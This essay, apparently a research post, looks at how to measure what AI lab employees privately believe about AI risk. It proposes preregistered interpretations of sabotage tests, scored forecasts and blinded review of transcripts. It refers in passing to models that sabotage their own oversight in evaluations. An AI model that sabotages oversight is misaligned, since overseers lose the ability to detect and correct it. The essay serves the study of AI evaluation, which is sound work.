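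The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it, and on the same day Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". A signature from Meta is therefore better evidence of the signer's own belief than one from Anthropic, where signing meant agreeing with the company's position.

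It's also hard to tell from a signature how worried someone is. The signatories didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the signatories he had talked to don't want a pause, only the option of one. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% could sign as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50%.

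Axios reported more specifically in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their labs' strongest models were unsafe to release. People who talk to a reporter anonymously risk their jobs and gain no public credit, so they probably mean what they say. But worried employees have more reason to talk than contented ones. If only 1% of a lab's 5,000 employees held this view, that would still be 50 people, about twice as many as Axios needed. Whether "many" is accurate depends on how well the sources know their colleagues' opinions.

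### Disagreement inside labs

Disagreement within a lab may well be as large as disagreement between labs. Some of Axios's sources thought the problems were fixable, while others thought training should stop. At Meta, the chief scientist and the chief executive took opposite tones on the same day.

Suppose employees at one lab put the chance of a serious AI disaster at 30% on average, employees at another put it at 40%, and the standard deviation within each lab is 15 points. Two employees picked at random from the same lab would then differ by about 17 points on average, more than the 10-point gap between the labs' averages. Describing these labs as two camps would be misleading, even if they never agreed in their press releases.

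The gap between labs can also grow without anyone changing their mind. For example, two labs might each have 100 employees, half of whom put the risk at 40% and half at 10%, so that both labs average 25%. If 20 worried employees move from the first lab to the second and 20 calm ones move the other way, the averages become 19% and 31%. Something like this happened on a small scale when Jan Leike and other safety researchers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Such moves do polarize the labs, but the wider gap isn't evidence of how anyone interpreted a test.

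Promotions can have the same effect on a lab's leadership. If a more relaxed executive replaces a cautious one, the lab's private belief can change suddenly. An outsider who noticed the change of tone might attribute it to strategy or new evidence when only the leadership had changed.

### A better way to measure the gap

Most of these problems come from measuring belief after the fact, using statements that labs made for other purposes. An independent group could collect better evidence in advance, without waiting for a lawsuit.

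Labs could register how they would interpret a test result before anyone knows it. Before a sabotage test, each lab would give an outside group its prior probability that the model is misaligned, and the probability of each outcome if the model were misaligned and if it were sound. Suppose a lab with a prior of 10% registers that a failure would be four times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one. If the model fails, the lab's probability of misalignment should rise to about 31%. The lab could still call the failure an artefact, but it would have to say what it had learned about the test since registering. It could also register misleading numbers, but it would have to choose them before knowing whether it would want to play down a failure or publicise a pass.

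Staff could make forecasts that are scored for accuracy. A common method, the *Brier score*, gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say so and 0.25 if they say 10%, so they do best by reporting what they believe. The questions would need clear answers within a few months. For example, staff could forecast whether an outside tester will find that a lab's next model sabotages its oversight in more than a tenth of runs. Graham explains that clear answers matter in surveys because, if respondents and researchers disagree about what is true, payment for correct answers may only encourage people to guess what the researchers think.

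The organizers would have to pick employees at random instead of asking for volunteers, and publish how many refused. With 200 forecasts from each lab and a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between the labs would have a margin of error of about three points. A payment of a few dollars might not outweigh loyalty for someone who holds millions in shares, but anonymity would remove most of the reward for a loyal answer. Employees who could affect the outcome of a question shouldn't forecast it.

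Forecasts alone wouldn't be enough, because two people can agree that a model will fail a test and disagree about what the failure means. To measure that second kind of disagreement, staff at both labs could judge the same transcripts, with the name of the lab that built the model hidden from a random half of the staff. Any difference between the two groups' judgements would show how much the name affects them. The estimate would probably be too low, because researchers may recognize a model from its style, and rewriting the transcripts to disguise it could remove some of the evidence.

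Suppose two labs' public statements about a failure are 30 points apart. In confidential ratings, their staff are 14 points apart when they can see whose model failed and 8 points apart when they can't. Then about 8 points of the public gap reflect real disagreement about the evidence, another 6 come from loyalty or motivated belief, and the remaining 16 come from slant, noise and any difference between the staff and their leaders. Having the leaders give ratings too would help show how much that last difference matters, but there are so few of them that it would be hard to keep their answers anonymous.

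METR would be a plausible organizer, since it already has confidential access to Anthropic's employees and has worked on site at OpenAI. The labs' lawyers would be the main obstacle. A forecast that a model will probably misbehave is the kind of document a plaintiff would want, and publishing only the averages wouldn't protect the individual answers from a subpoena. The organizers could avoid that by never recording who gave which answer, but then they couldn't track how each person's beliefs change from one result to the next.
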